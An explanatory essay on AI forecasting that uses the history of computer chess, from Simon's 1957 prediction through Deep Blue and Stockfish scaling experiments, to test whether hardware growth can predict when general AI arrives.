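# Chess, Computing Power and the Timing of General AI

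## What does it mean to say that computing power decides when a task falls to machines?

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence (AI), told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that a digital computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, "unless the rules bar it from competition". He had prepared the address with Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). In May 1997, almost forty years after the speech, IBM's purpose-built machine Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ in six games at normal tournament speed. *Historic trends in chess AI*, by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, dates superhuman chess from that match.

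Simon's forecast was thirty years off. In an interview long afterwards, he attributed the error to the slowness of 1950s machines. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), which reprints much of the lecture, likewise notes that computing power doubled many times between the forecast and the win.

That explanation suggests a way of forecasting. Before a machine can do a task as well as a person, it needs a method, people to turn the method into a working program, often a body of data, and enough computing power to run the program in reasonable time. Saying that computing power decides the date means that it is the last requirement to be met, when everything else is ready or nearly ready. If tasks usually go this way, a forecaster can estimate how much calculation a task requires and extend the trend in computer speed, without having to foresee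 any inventions.

Some forecasters have applied this reasoning to AI as a whole. The best known is the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, argued that AI programs improve at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware, and predicted that cheap machines would match the brain's processing power in the 2020s. Laid out in full, the argument has four steps:

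1. Narrow tasks such as chess reached human level soon after hardware crossed a threshold.
2. General intelligence has a threshold too.
3. Hardware will cross that threshold by some date, which one can estimate.
4. So general AI will arrive soon after that date.

Each step could be false while the others hold, and a good deal hangs on what "threshold", "human level" and "soon" mean.

### Measuring computing power

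Compute is the amount of calculation that a program uses, or the amount available to it. Moravec and other writers of the 1990s measured a computer's speed in MIPS, millions of instructions per second. Current work uses the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A machine's speed is measured in FLOP per second, and the size of a computation in total FLOP. A machine that performs 10^15 FLOP per second for a million seconds (about eleven and a half days) does 10^21 FLOP. An instruction and a FLOP are different units, and conversions between the two are rough.

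A rough estimate of the computing power a task needs is often good enough, because computing power grows so fast that people count it in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. If the computing power a fixed sum buys doubles every two years, a tenfold gain takes 3.3 doublings, or between six and seven years. A forecaster who misjudges a task's needs by a factor of ten therefore misses the date by less than seven years, and one who is wrong by a factor of a thousand misses it by about twenty. This tolerance for bad estimates is a large part of the method's appeal, but it disappears if hardware growth slows down.

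It also matters whether the computing power is needed to run a system or to train it. Running compute is what a finished system uses while it performs the task, as when a chess machine searches through moves during a game. Training compute is what the makers of a learned system use beforehand to adjust it on examples or practice games. Running compute was what mattered for Deep Blue, but training can be the larger obstacle for a learned system. A laboratory might own hardware fast enough to run a human-level system and still be unable to afford to train one.

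The compute threshold for a task is the least compute with which a given method reaches human level. The words "a given method" are important. A better chess program needs less hardware to play equally well, so the threshold falls as methods improve, and there is no single amount of compute that chess requires. The lag is the time between hardware reaching the threshold and a machine reaching human level:

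date of human-level performance = date hardware reaches the threshold + lag

As it stands, this only describes successes after the fact. It can forecast them only if one can estimate the threshold before anyone has succeeded and the lag is short or at least predictable.

### Beating everyone and playing perfectly

In September 2026 Elon Musk wrote on X that chess would be "fully solved one day", because so few of the legal moves are worth considering. Chess programs do discard most moves, as Dornbusch (2026) granted in *Elon Musk affirme que les échecs seront « entièrement résolus »*. But in game theory, solving a game means proving what happens when neither side makes a mistake, which is a stricter standard than machines beating every human, the usual meaning in conversation.

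A program can outplay all humans at a game years before the game is solved, as checkers shows. Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues (2007), in *Checkers Is Solved*, proved that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. Their program Chinook had been much stronger than all human players since 1996, eleven years before the proof. They distinguished three levels of solution. A game is ultra-weakly solved when the result of perfect play is known but no way of achieving it is. It is weakly solved when a strategy is also known that secures the result from the starting position, and strongly solved when the result is known for every position that can arise. Checkers is weakly solved. They worked backwards from the end of the game to build a database of every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion, and searched forwards from the opening until the lines of play reached positions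 in the database.

The project also shows clearly what faster machines can do. Schaeffer and colleagues took seven years, from 1989 to 1996, to compute the databases for positions with up to eight pieces. They then gave up because the full proof was still too hard. When they started again in 2001, recomputing the same databases took a month.

They named Othello as the next popular game likely to be solved, and they were right. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, used a supercomputer and a modified version of an existing Othello program to prove that Othello too is a draw under perfect play. Othello programs had been superhuman for many years by then. Takizawa credits the result to more efficient search, since the problem was still hard even on a modern cluster.

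Chess is still unsolved in the strict sense, because perfect play is known only for endings with a handful of pieces. Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions, while Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that chess has between 10^40 and 10^50. Perfect chess would therefore take far more computing power than beating Kasparov did, and Musk's forecast has little to do with Simon's. In the argument about general AI, a task "falls" when machines match or beat the best people, even if they don't do it perfectly.

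For chess there is an unusually good measure of that. The Elo rating system places players on a scale on which the gap between two of them gives the expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. If a player's rating exceeds the opponent's by D points, then

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

When two players have equal ratings, D is 0 and the expected score is 0.5. With a lead of 200 points, the stronger player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 0.76, so that player should take roughly 76 points from 100 games. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* puts a master at 2200, a grandmaster at 2500, Kasparov at his peak at 2851, and today's programs far over 3000. By the formula, Kasparov at his peak should have scored about 0.88 against a player rated 2500.

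Only differences between Elo ratings matter, so adding 500 points to every player's rating would not change any prediction. Ratings from separate pools of players are not strictly comparable. A single match also measures the difference between two players imprecisely. Deep Blue's score of 3½ out of 6 corresponds to a lead of just under 60 points, but a different result in one game would have erased that lead. Still, few other activities have a measure this good. There is no Elo scale for running a company or raising a child, so people can disagree about whether a machine has reached human level at such tasks even when they have all the evidence.

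### Narrow and general

Deep Blue was narrow AI, a system for one task. General AI (AGI) is a system that can do the range of intellectual work people can do, including tasks nobody built it for. A system can have either kind of ability without the other. In 2025, AI models that people use for everyday tasks such as writing and programming played in a chess tournament. OpenAI's o3 won it unbeaten, while its opponent in the final, xAI's Grok 4, lost its queen repeatedly, according to BBC's *OpenAI beats Elon Musk's Grok in AI chess tournament*. These models could do many kinds of task that Deep Blue couldn't, but some of them made chess blunders well below the standard of a club player.

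Definitions of general AI vary a lot, and the forecast dates vary with them. In the 1957 lecture Simon expected machines to handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". He gave no date beyond "a visible future", and Muehlhauser (2016), a study of past AI forecasts, singles out this vagueness. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* uses an economic test, which AI passes if it can replace people cost-effectively in more than 95% of economic activity, including jobs that do not exist yet. A machine could pass a written test of every academic subject and still fail this economic test badly. Comparing two forecasts of general AI makes little sense without checking whether they predict the same thing.

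### What would count for or against each step

Chess alone is not enough to support the claim about narrow tasks. Good support would be a list of tasks chosen without knowing how they turned out, a compute threshold for each that does not come from the winning machine, and a short lag in every case between hardware reaching the threshold and a machine succeeding. The independent threshold is the hardest of these to get. If we take Deep Blue's speed as the compute that champion chess requires, the lag is zero, and it would have been zero whenever a machine had won. Two kinds of task count against the claim: those for which hardware was ample for decades before somebody found the method, and those that a clever method solved on slow machines. The choice of examples can also mislead. Simon made four forecasts in 1957, about chess, an important new theorem, music of real aesthetic value, and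 psychological theories in the form of programs. People remember the one about chess, perhaps because it has an obvious date on which it came true.

Human brains are finite physical objects, so some finite amount of processing, suitably organized, is enough for general intelligence. But the amount needed depends on the method. By the 1990s chess programmers had a method and could watch it improve on faster machines. Nobody then had a method for general intelligence, and an estimate based on the brain gives the threshold only for the brain's own method, which nobody knew how to write down. Evidence for extending the argument from chess to general intelligence would be a working method whose general ability rises steadily with compute, and which lets researchers estimate how much more is needed. The extension would be doubtful if broad competence turned out to depend mainly on something other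 than calculation, such as experience of the physical world, or if reasonable estimates of the threshold differed by ten orders of magnitude.

An older objection comes from the mathematician Richard Bellman. As Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount, he complained in 1958 that it was irresponsible to speak of machines that think, learn and create without carefully stating what the words meant. Simon and Newell (1958), in their *Letter to the Editor*, defended themselves against the charges of being incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist. Bellman's complaint is weaker against the forecasts, because a chess champion is clearly defined. It applies much better to general intelligence, because we cannot say how much computing power an ability requires until we define it.

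The early enthusiasm for chess rested on the belief that a program able to play great chess would contain the principles of all intelligent behavior. Many of the first AI researchers held this belief, according to a history that Muehlhauser quotes. The four steps do not depend on it. The hardware argument treats chess as one data point about timing, so finding that chess programs are useless for anything else would not undermine it.

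Predicting when hardware will reach a given threshold looks like the safest step in the argument, because there are long records of computer speed. The date still depends on which machines one counts. Moravec (1998) put the brain at about 100 million MIPS and noted that the largest supercomputers of the day, at a few million, were already close. He did not expect anyone to use them for AI, because they cost tens of millions of dollars and physicists needed them for simulations, so his forecast was about cheap machines. A forecaster who expects governments or companies to pay for the largest machines could use the same threshold and trend to reach a much earlier date. A marked slowing in the growth of affordable computing power would be evidence against this step.

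The conclusion then holds only if the lag for general AI is short. Moravec (1998), in *ROBOT*, expected machines to begin matching people in more common skills as general-purpose computers surpassed Deep Blue's specialized strength. The opposite possibility is a hardware overhang, in which the machines are fast enough but the methods for using them well are missing. An overhang could last a year or fifty years, and we could not tell which from the speed of the hardware.

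Extrapolation could go wrong even in chess, where the method was known and there was a good scale for measuring progress. Deep Blue's designers had once published a graph on which their machine's rating would reach 3200 by 1992. They later went into its first match with Kasparov hoping it would play at about 2800, and it lost. In *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, an interview after that match, Scientific American asked them what had happened to the 3200 rating. C. J. Tan, who managed the project, answered that the work had taken longer than expected. His colleague Murray Campbell replied that they had never predicted 3200, and that readers had missed the careful wording "If present trends continue" around the graph.

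## How did chess programs turn faster hardware into stronger play?

Deep Blue's designers could plot rating against speed because chess programs used the same basic method for half a century, and that method played measurably better on faster machines. The mathematician Claude Shannon described it in a 1949 talk. A computer could in principle play perfect chess by following every line of play to the end of the game and working backwards, but Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, showed that this would take far too long. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side leads to about 1,000 possibilities, and 40 such pairs lead to 10^120. A machine that calculated a million lines per second would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. Shannon instead proposed stopping the search after a few moves and estimating which side was better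 off in the positions reached.

### Searching and scoring

A program of this kind needs a move generator, which lists the legal moves in a position, and an evaluation function, which turns a position into a number. Shannon gave an example, measured in pawns:

f = 200k + 9q + 5r + 3(b + n) + p − 0.5w + 0.1m

Each letter stands for White's total minus Black's. The first six are for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns, w is for pawn weaknesses (doubled, backward or isolated pawns), and m is for available moves. The king's weight of 200 exceeds all the other terms combined, so the program will give up any amount of material to avoid checkmate. Shannon called the smaller coefficients rough estimates.

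The program then uses these numbers to choose a move by minimax, which assumes that White picks the move with the highest value and Black picks the reply with the lowest. In Shannon's small example, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each, which makes nine positions to evaluate. The lowest scores Black can reach after White's three moves are +1, −7 and −6. White should therefore play the first move, and the starting position is worth +1. With more plies (a ply is one move by one side), the program repeats this step from the last level back to the first.

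Stopping at a fixed depth causes errors in the middle of an exchange. If White has just captured a queen and Black is about to recapture, the formula puts White nine pawns ahead. Programmers dealt with this using quiescence search, which continues past the normal limit through captures, and sometimes checks, until the position settles. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) reports an early measurement showing that a program with quiescence search could play about as well as one without it that looked four plies deeper. Quiescence search multiplies the number of positions searched by two to four, while four more plies can multiply it by a thousand.

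### Why one more ply costs six times the compute

If each position has b legal moves, looking d plies ahead means evaluating b^d positions. In chess b is around 35, so each additional ply would take about 35 times as much work, and even a very large gain in speed would add little depth.

Alpha-beta pruning greatly reduces the computation needed without changing the answer. In Shannon's example, suppose the program has found that White's first move is worth +1. If it then finds a reply to the second move that brings the score down to −7, it can skip Black's other replies, because the second move is now worth at most −7. It can likewise stop examining the third move once it finds the reply worth −6. If it checks those two replies first, it evaluates five positions instead of nine.

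The saving grows with depth. The program has to check a good move against every reply, but it needs only one refutation of a bad move. Levels at which it examines all b moves therefore alternate with levels at which it examines one, and the product b × 1 × b × 1 over d plies comes to about b^(d/2). For an even number of plies and perfect ordering, the exact count is 2b^(d/2) − 1, which gives five when b is 3 and d is 2. For b = 35 the numbers are:

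| Plies | Positions without pruning | Positions with alpha-beta and perfect ordering |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 million | 2,400 |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 3 million |
| 12 | 3.4 × 10^18 | 3.7 billion |

Alpha-beta lets a program look about twice as far ahead for the same work, because each extra ply multiplies the work by an average of √35, or about six, instead of 35. This depends on trying good moves first. If a program tries the worst moves first, alpha-beta saves no work. Real programs get reasonably close to the ideal with simple tricks that Regan describes, such as using the results of a shallow search to order the moves for a deeper one, or starting with a move that has just refuted a similar line.

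This arithmetic explains why chess progress looked so regular. Search depth rises by one ply for each sixfold increase in speed. If each ply also adds about the same number of rating points, exponential growth in hardware speed produces a steady rise in rating. The factor of six follows from the rules of chess and the algorithm, but people had to measure how many rating points a ply adds.

### Searching everything or searching selectively

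Shannon's Type A program examines every move to a fixed depth, while his Type B drops moves that look pointless and follows the promising ones further. Type B resembles how people play, and it seemed the sensible choice in the 1950s, when computers could examine every move only to a very shallow depth. Hsu notes that early programs concentrated on imitating human chess thinking.

A selective program must judge a move before it has looked at the consequences. A queen sacrifice that forces checkmate looks terrible at first. If the program discards one such move for its opponent, minimax passes the error back to the current position, and the program allows the checkmate. A full search spends most of its time on silly moves, but it doesn't miss anything decisive within its depth. It also makes better use of a faster machine because it looks further ahead, while a selective program is still limited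 by its programmer's judgement about which moves to drop.

Belle, a full-search machine from Bell Laboratories, tied for first place with the program Chaos at the 1980 world computer championship and then beat it convincingly in a playoff. In *A Short History of Computer Chess* (1990), Marsland called this perhaps the best evidence up to then that deeper search could more than make up for a lack of chess knowledge, an idea that many AI researchers had resisted. Blitz searched selectively at first, but the time this saved often did not justify the risk. Its programmers switched to full search when they got access to a Cray supercomputer, and the program won the 1983 championship as Cray Blitz.

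Selective search later returned as an addition to full search. By the late 1980s, all the leading programs extended some lines well past the basic depth. Full search remained the foundation, and once it was deep enough to guard against oversights, programs could also be selective.

### From Bernstein to Belle

Alan Turing had no machine that could run his chess algorithm, so he worked through it by hand, taking 15 to 30 minutes per move. By 1957 Alex Bernstein had a program that could play a full game on an IBM 704 mainframe, as Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) recount in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. Mac Hack, which Richard Greenblatt and others wrote at MIT in the mid-1960s, was better than most casual players. It ordered moves and evaluated positions more cleverly than its predecessors, and it kept a table of positions it had already examined so it didn't have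 to search them twice.

In 1976, Northwestern University's program Chess 4.5 played at the level of a strong amateur on a Cyber 176 supercomputer, according to *Deep Blue System Overview* (Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, 1995). This was more than one full class (200 rating points) above its level on its usual computer, which was ten times slower. The program was the same on both machines, so the extra strength came from the hardware.

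At Bell Laboratories, Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built Belle, a machine designed only for chess. Shannon had wished in 1950 for a computer with a "chess organ" in place of its arithmetic unit, but thought it would be too expensive. The Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge* reports that Belle cost $17,000 and could examine 160,000 positions per second by 1980. Belle searched about eight plies in the middle of a game and became the first machine to play at the level of an American national master.

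A machine's apparent strength also depended on the time allowed for a game. A computer first beat a grandmaster in 1977, in a game with five minutes per player, but none did so in a regulation game until 1988. With more time to think, strong players made fewer of the simple mistakes that computers could exploit. Humans could also gain an advantage by preparing for a match. In 1984 David Levy, an International Master, beat Cray Blitz, a program of comparable strength, 4–0 because he knew what computers played badly. Deep Thought beat him by the same score in 1989.

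### What a ply was worth

Ken Thompson measured the value of depth by playing two copies of Belle against each other, identical except that one searched a ply deeper. He converted the score of each match into a rating difference. In his first experiment, with depths from three to eight plies, each extra ply added 246 points on average. He and Condon then tested depths from four to nine plies and found an average gain of 217 points per ply. A common rule of thumb from this period was that doubling a machine's speed added 100 points.

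Each of these matches had only 20 games. In one, the version searching five plies scored 14½ points against the version searching four, a lead of about 170 rating points. The usual error formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 20 to 425 points for the true lead. Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, reanalysed the published self-play experiments and found that none had enough games to measure the differences reliably. Still, five other programs gave broadly similar averages, between 195 and 232 points per ply or, for one that varied its speed, 109 per doubling. Chance alone is unlikely to have produced that agreement.

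It was harder to establish whether the gain shrinks at greater depths, which mattered a great deal to anyone planning a faster machine. Belle's second experiment suggested that it does. Hsu, Campbell and Hoane write that Thompson saw the improvement taper off seriously beyond eight plies, but that this did not happen when faster machines appeared. Heinz then tested the question more rigorously and found diminishing returns in 17,150 games between copies of the commercial program Fritz 6 at depths from 5 to 12 plies. In a larger version of the same experiment, the gain fell from 169 points per ply at a depth of six to 84 at a depth of twelve. As depth increased, the deeper-searching program won less often and drew more, while its share of losses stayed about the same.

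So the straight line was a gentle curve, but the early experiments were too small to show it. For forecasting, it was enough that the most advanced machines would still gain substantially from the next sixfold increase in speed. Thompson recalled in 2005 that his rough calculations from the early 1980s had pointed to world-class play at around 12 or 13 plies.

### Deep Thought and Deep Blue

Feng-hsiung Hsu started his own chess machine at Carnegie Mellon University in 1985, with a move generator that fitted on a single chip and refined Belle's design. One of his original goals was to see what would happen if a machine like Belle ran a thousand times faster. In 1988 the resulting machine, Deep Thought, became the first to play at grandmaster level over 25 consecutive rated games, with a rating above 2650 on the American scale.

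That was about 400 points more than Belle, although Deep Thought's 700,000 positions per second made it only four or five times as fast. On Belle's curve the extra speed was worth less than 200 points, so a good part of the improvement did not come from raw speed. Hsu and colleagues found the difference difficult to explain. They suggested that Belle might not have suited high speeds, that selective extensions had improved, and that deep searches might call for different chess knowledge.

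In October 1989 Kasparov easily beat Deep Thought in an exhibition match. Hsu and Campbell then moved on to the next machine at IBM, and the reasoning they later published with Hoane is as close as chess came to an advance estimate of a compute threshold. Kasparov was about 350 rating points stronger, and they counted his study of all the machine's games as another 200, so they had 550 points to make up. They estimated that this would take three more plies of search, if the gain per ply held up. Each ply required six times the speed, so three required 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 times Deep Thought's 700,000 positions per second, or about 150 million.

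Accounts of Deep Blue disagree about its size and speed, partly because some give a peak rate and others an average. According to Hsu, who designed the chips, the 1997 machine had 480 of them, controlled by the 30 processors of an IBM supercomputer. Each chip could search 2 to 2.5 million positions per second, so the whole machine could search at most about one billion per second, but in practice it sustained 200 million.

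The machine divided a 12-ply search into three parts. One processor searched the first four plies, which multiplied the number of positions by about a thousand. All 30 processors then searched the next four, which multiplied it by about a thousand again, and the chess chips searched the last four plies and the captures that followed. Software searched the first eight plies but handled less than 1% of the positions, so the programmers could make its search very selective without slowing the machine down. The search followed forcing lines to a depth of about 40 plies.

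These figures agree well with the alpha-beta arithmetic. Deep Blue searched four plies deeper than Belle and was 1,250 times as fast, which is close to 6^4. At 200 million positions per second, it could examine 36 billion in three minutes. Even with perfect move ordering, a 12-ply search must examine at least 3.7 billion positions, and a 13-ply search at least 66 billion.

An earlier version of Deep Blue played Kasparov in Philadelphia in 1996. The match was level after four games, but Kasparov then identified the machine's weaknesses and won the last two. "Computation speed alone apparently didn't suffice," Hsu concluded. He revised the chip for the 1997 rematch, this time putting chess knowledge ahead of speed. The team could adjust the weight of each feature in the evaluation function from software, and did so between games. Hsu thought that more work on the software could have made the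 machine two to four times faster, but the team spent the time on chess knowledge.

The estimate of 150 million positions per second was close to the speed of the machine that won by a single point, which ran at 200 million. This may have been partly luck. The same 1995 paper raised the possibility that eight chips, searching perhaps 24 to 40 million positions per second, could be level with Kasparov if he came unprepared, and the planned final machine was to reach a billion. A forecaster could reasonably have picked any of these numbers. But even going from 24 million to a billion would take only about eight years if speed doubled every 18 months.

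### Forecasting the date from 1983

Predicting the year of Kasparov's defeat from Belle's rating would have required a target rating, the number of rating points gained from each tenfold increase in compute, and the growth rate of compute.

Hsu and colleagues say Belle reached master level in 1982, while Schaeffer's *(Game-)tree searcher search* dates the official recognition to 1983. Robert Hyatt, one of Cray Blitz's programmers, recalled in the forum thread *Question about Program called Belle* that Belle received its master's certificate at the 1983 world championship. The certificate required a rating of at least 2200 over 24 or more games. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where one of Cray Blitz's programmers worked, gives Belle's rating that year as 2250, though Hyatt says that was Cray Blitz's rating. Belle was in any case at or a little above 2200, so 2250 in 1983 is close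 enough for the example.

For the target, Hsu and colleagues put Kasparov about 200 points above a machine rated close to 2600, so 2800 is a fair round number. This leaves 550 points to gain. Thompson, Ge and Manso found that a tenfold increase in compute went with 242 more Elo points, in a regression on chess programs from 1957 to 2019. The compute needed is then

10^(550/242) ≈ 187 times Belle's

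A 187-fold increase in compute takes about 7.5 doublings. At the often-quoted rate of one doubling every 18 months, that is a little over 11 years, which puts the crossing in 1994. Thompson, Ge and Manso also measured how fast the compute of chess machines grew, and found an average of 38% per year. At that rate the increase takes about 16 years, which puts the crossing in 1999. Deep Blue won in 1997, between the two dates.

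It is a much better result than Simon's thirty-year error, but nobody in 1983 could have obtained it this way. The 242-point slope comes from data that mostly did not exist yet. It also absorbs improvements in software, because the programs that ran on faster machines were usually newer and better written. A forecaster in 1983 would have had the rule of 100 points per doubling. The Deep Blue team later planned with a more cautious figure, 200 points per tenfold increase in speed. The choice makes a difference of several years:

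| Rating gain from compute | Doubling every 18 months | Growth of 38% per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points per doubling | 1991 | 1995 |
| 242 points per tenfold increase | 1994 | 1999 |
| 200 points per tenfold increase | 1997 | 2003 |

American and international ratings use different scales, and with the 242-point slope, every 100 points of mismatch also moves the dates by two or three years.

Another reason not to be too impressed by the middle row is that the forecast's errors partly cancelled. Between Belle in 1983 and Deep Blue in 1997, search speed grew by about 66% per year, faster than either rate the forecast assumed, because IBM paid for hundreds of special chips. At 242 points per tenfold increase in speed, Deep Blue, which was 1,250 times as fast as Belle, should have gained about 750 points and reached 3000, but it did not play at that level. The forecast's slope was too steep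 and, in the 38% case, its growth rate was too slow.

Even so, all six dates fall within about six years of the world champion's defeat. A forecaster who knew only roughly how much speed improved play and how quickly computer speed was growing would have placed the defeat in the right period. This was possible because in 1983 a machine already played respectable chess by a method known to improve with speed, whereas Simon had no such machine in 1957.

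### Why chess rewarded speed

The rules of chess are short and exact, so a program can simulate the game perfectly using only computation. It can make a move, look at the result and take it back billions of times before choosing one. Hsu's chips had the rules built into their wiring. The simulation also stays accurate however far ahead it goes. The position Deep Blue reached after 40 plies was exactly the one that would appear on the board if both sides played those moves. Someone planning a negotiation ten steps ahead has to guess how each step will change the situation, and a faster computer would only produce more guesses.

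Chess also has a clear score. Checkmate is unambiguous, and counting the pieces is a crude but useful guide to who is winning long before checkmate. Shannon could write a workable evaluation function in one line because chess players had already agreed on what each piece was worth. Programmers could also use game results to test a change by playing the new version against the old one. This showed them whether the new version was better, though 20 games were far too few to measure by how much.

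In Heinz's experiment, an extra ply still made Fritz 6 stronger at 12 plies, the basic depth at which Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov. The algorithm didn't guarantee this. An extra ply could have added 200 rating points among amateurs and almost none among grandmasters, for example if grandmaster play had depended on plans too long for any feasible search to find. If the gains from speed had run out below Kasparov's level, faster hardware would not have been enough to beat him.

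## How much of the progress in chess came from hardware and how much from software?

The slope of 242 points used in the 1983 example comes from a line that Thompson and colleagues fitted to 31 chess programs. The programs span six decades, during which their compute grew about a hundred-million-fold and their ratings rose by an average of 37.6 points a year. Differences in compute explain 88% of the variation in rating. Everything else, including better algorithms, accounts for the other 12%, so nearly all of the progress seems to have come from hardware.

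By contrast, experiments that run new programs on slow machines, or old programs on fast ones, show that software matters about as much as hardware, and over some periods more.

### Two things that rose together

The 88% has the same weakness as the slope, since the programs on faster machines were usually newer too. Suppose that a tenfold increase in compute adds h points to an unchanged program, that better programming adds s points a year, and that compute grows by g factors of ten a year. Ratings then rise by hg + s points a year, and a line drawn through ratings against compute has

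slope = h + s/g

With compute growing by 38% a year, g is about 0.14. A slope of 242 is then consistent with hardware being worth 242 points per tenfold increase (h = 242) and programmers adding nothing, with hardware being worth 121 points and programmers adding 17 a year, or with hardware being worth nothing and programmers adding 34 a year. The data points would lie equally close to the line in all three cases. If compute had grown at a perfectly steady rate, the calendar year would have explained exactly as much of the variation as compute did.

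Hardware accounts for some of the progress, because Belle and Fritz played better when they searched deeper. Thompson and colleagues base their causal claims on engineering experiments like these, not on the regression. But the experiments don't show how much software contributed. Software may also have contributed to the slope they found for the board game Go, which is nearly identical to the one for chess, and to their correlation for protein folding. They also caution that chess programs ran on cheaper machines after 1997, so programmers may have been less careful to check that extra compute was worth paying for.

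A jump in chess program ratings in 2008 shows how easily gains from hardware and software can be confused. The Swedish Chess Computer Association, which had rated programs since the 1980s, moved its tests to much faster machines at about the time a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead, and the top rating jumped. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) could separate the two causes only because two other rating lists, which had not changed their hardware, also jumped. The average program on the Swedish list gained about 120 points from the new machines, and the rest of the jump in the top rating came from Rybka. For most of the history of computer chess, there is no second list for comparison.

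Grace pointed out an older version of the same mistake. David Levy and the computer scientist Monty Newborn supported the figure of 200 points per ply by showing that the best programs gained 200 points for each ply that faster hardware added between 1978 and 1989. Their argument assumes that better software contributed almost nothing in those eleven years, which Grace found implausible.

She herself estimates that chess programs improved by about 50 points a year over four decades, with hardware responsible for around half. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) explains that she took the value of a hardware doubling from the literature and credited software with the remaining improvement. At 60 points per doubling, a figure she found in forum folklore, and one doubling every two years, hardware would supply 30 of the 50 points. The hardware estimates are very noisy,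 as she said. One change of test machines implied that doubling the processor's speed added somewhere between 0 and 30 points.

Comparing programs on equal hardware isolates the effect of software more cleanly. Grace found that Rybka 4.1 was rated about 200 points higher than Rybka 1.1, the best program of 2006, when both ran on equivalent machines. But this gain came in an unusual burst, so it doesn't show the rate of software progress over the whole period.

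### What the programmers changed

A good part of the software gain came from reducing the computation needed to search one ply deeper. According to Regan, each extra ply once multiplied the computation by about six, and later methods cut that factor to less than two. He credits two of these methods with much of the improvement.

With late move reductions, the program ranks moves using the previous, shallower search, then searches the most promising ones to full depth and the rest several plies less deeply. The null move is a quick test of whether a line is worth pursuing, in which the program lets its opponent move twice in a row. If the opponent is still losing after the free move, the program can usually stop searching that line. The test can fail in positions where every possible move harms the player who makes it, but these occur mostly in endgames, where a program can detect the risk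 in advance.

These are forms of selective search, with its usual risk of oversights, but they let a program search much deeper. Regan gives a test position in which Stockfish 8, a free chess program, needed a 26-ply search to settle on the right move, which took it less than 20 seconds on an eight-year-old PC. A 26-ply search means about 67 million positions at a factor of two per ply, but would mean more than 10^20 at a factor of six. Stockfish's 26 plies are worth less than 26 of Deep Blue's would be, because Stockfish searches most moves less deeply, but Deep Blue's basic search was only 12 plies.

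Some software improvements also depended on better hardware. A bitboard stores the squares that a type of piece occupies as a 64-bit number, with one bit for each square, so a program can work out where a rook can go in a few instructions. Programmers had discussed the idea since the late 1950s, but Regan writes that it won out decisively only when 64-bit processors arrived. It is hard to say whether that progress should be credited to hardware or software.

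### Stockfish on a 1994 desktop

The direct way to measure software progress is to slow down a modern program until it plays only as well as an old champion. The forum author hippke did this in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) with Stockfish 8, which was released in 2016 and was one of the strongest programs that did not use a neural network.

Stockfish 8 played 10,000 matches against slower copies of itself and a series of older programs, which calibrated the ratings. To imitate a slower machine, hippke reduced the number of positions the program could search in a game. Using old benchmarks, hippke then converted search speed to MIPS, and MIPS to the year when a processor of that speed went on sale. At the speed of a 2019 machine, Stockfish 8 was rated about 3400. Its rating fell to Kasparov's 2850 at 68 MIPS. Intel's 486-DX4, a 1994 desktop processor, ran at about 70 MIPS.

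So a desktop computer could have played at Kasparov's level three years before Deep Blue beat him, if anyone had known how to write Stockfish. The post put the error in the compute estimates at perhaps 20% and certainly under 50%, with up to two more years of uncertainty in the dates. The compute error is small compared with a gap of two or three orders of magnitude, but a two-year error in the dates could remove most of the three-year lead over Deep Blue. The result is also uncertain because hippke did not limit memory to what a 1994 PC would have had.

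In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), hippke redid the work in a form that other people could check. The starting point was a published rating of 3302 for Stockfish 8 on a known processor, at which speed it searched about 17.5 million positions per move. The program then played a copy of itself with half the time, and that copy played one with half as much again, through twelve halvings. Adding up the losses gives a rating for each speed. Grouped into three steps of a factor of 16, the results are:

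| Positions searched per move | Rating of Stockfish 8 | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 4,300 to 68,300 | 1903 to 2802 | about 750 |
| 68,300 to 1.1 million | 2802 to 3205 | about 335 |
| 1.1 million to 17.5 million | 3205 to 3302 | about 80 |

The program is the same throughout, so the differences in rating come from hardware alone. The gain from a tenfold increase in speed falls by a factor of nine from the slowest machines to the fastest. Individual halvings are noisy (one lowered the rating by 53 points and the next by 175), but noise can't produce a ninefold drop. A single slope such as 242 averages over these very different gains, and Grace's subtraction has the same weakness because it uses one value for a doubling.

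In the new graph, Stockfish 8 now reached Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1997 PC, while the programs actually in use at each date did not reach it on PCs until about 2006. hippke thought this graph more accurate than the first because it used Stockfish's measured speed on old processors instead of MIPS. The speeds matched to each year could still be off by a factor of a few.

If anything, the 1997 date looks late. Interpolating between rows of the full results shows that Stockfish 8 needs about 80,000 positions per move to play at 2850. The rating that anchors the experiment comes from games averaging 22.5 seconds per move, so this works out to about 3,600 positions per second. The post lists a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 at 6,200. Matches between versions of one program also tend to exaggerate rating differences, as hippke acknowledged in a later post. The slowed copies were therefore probably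 somewhat stronger than the table suggests, which also makes the estimated date too late.

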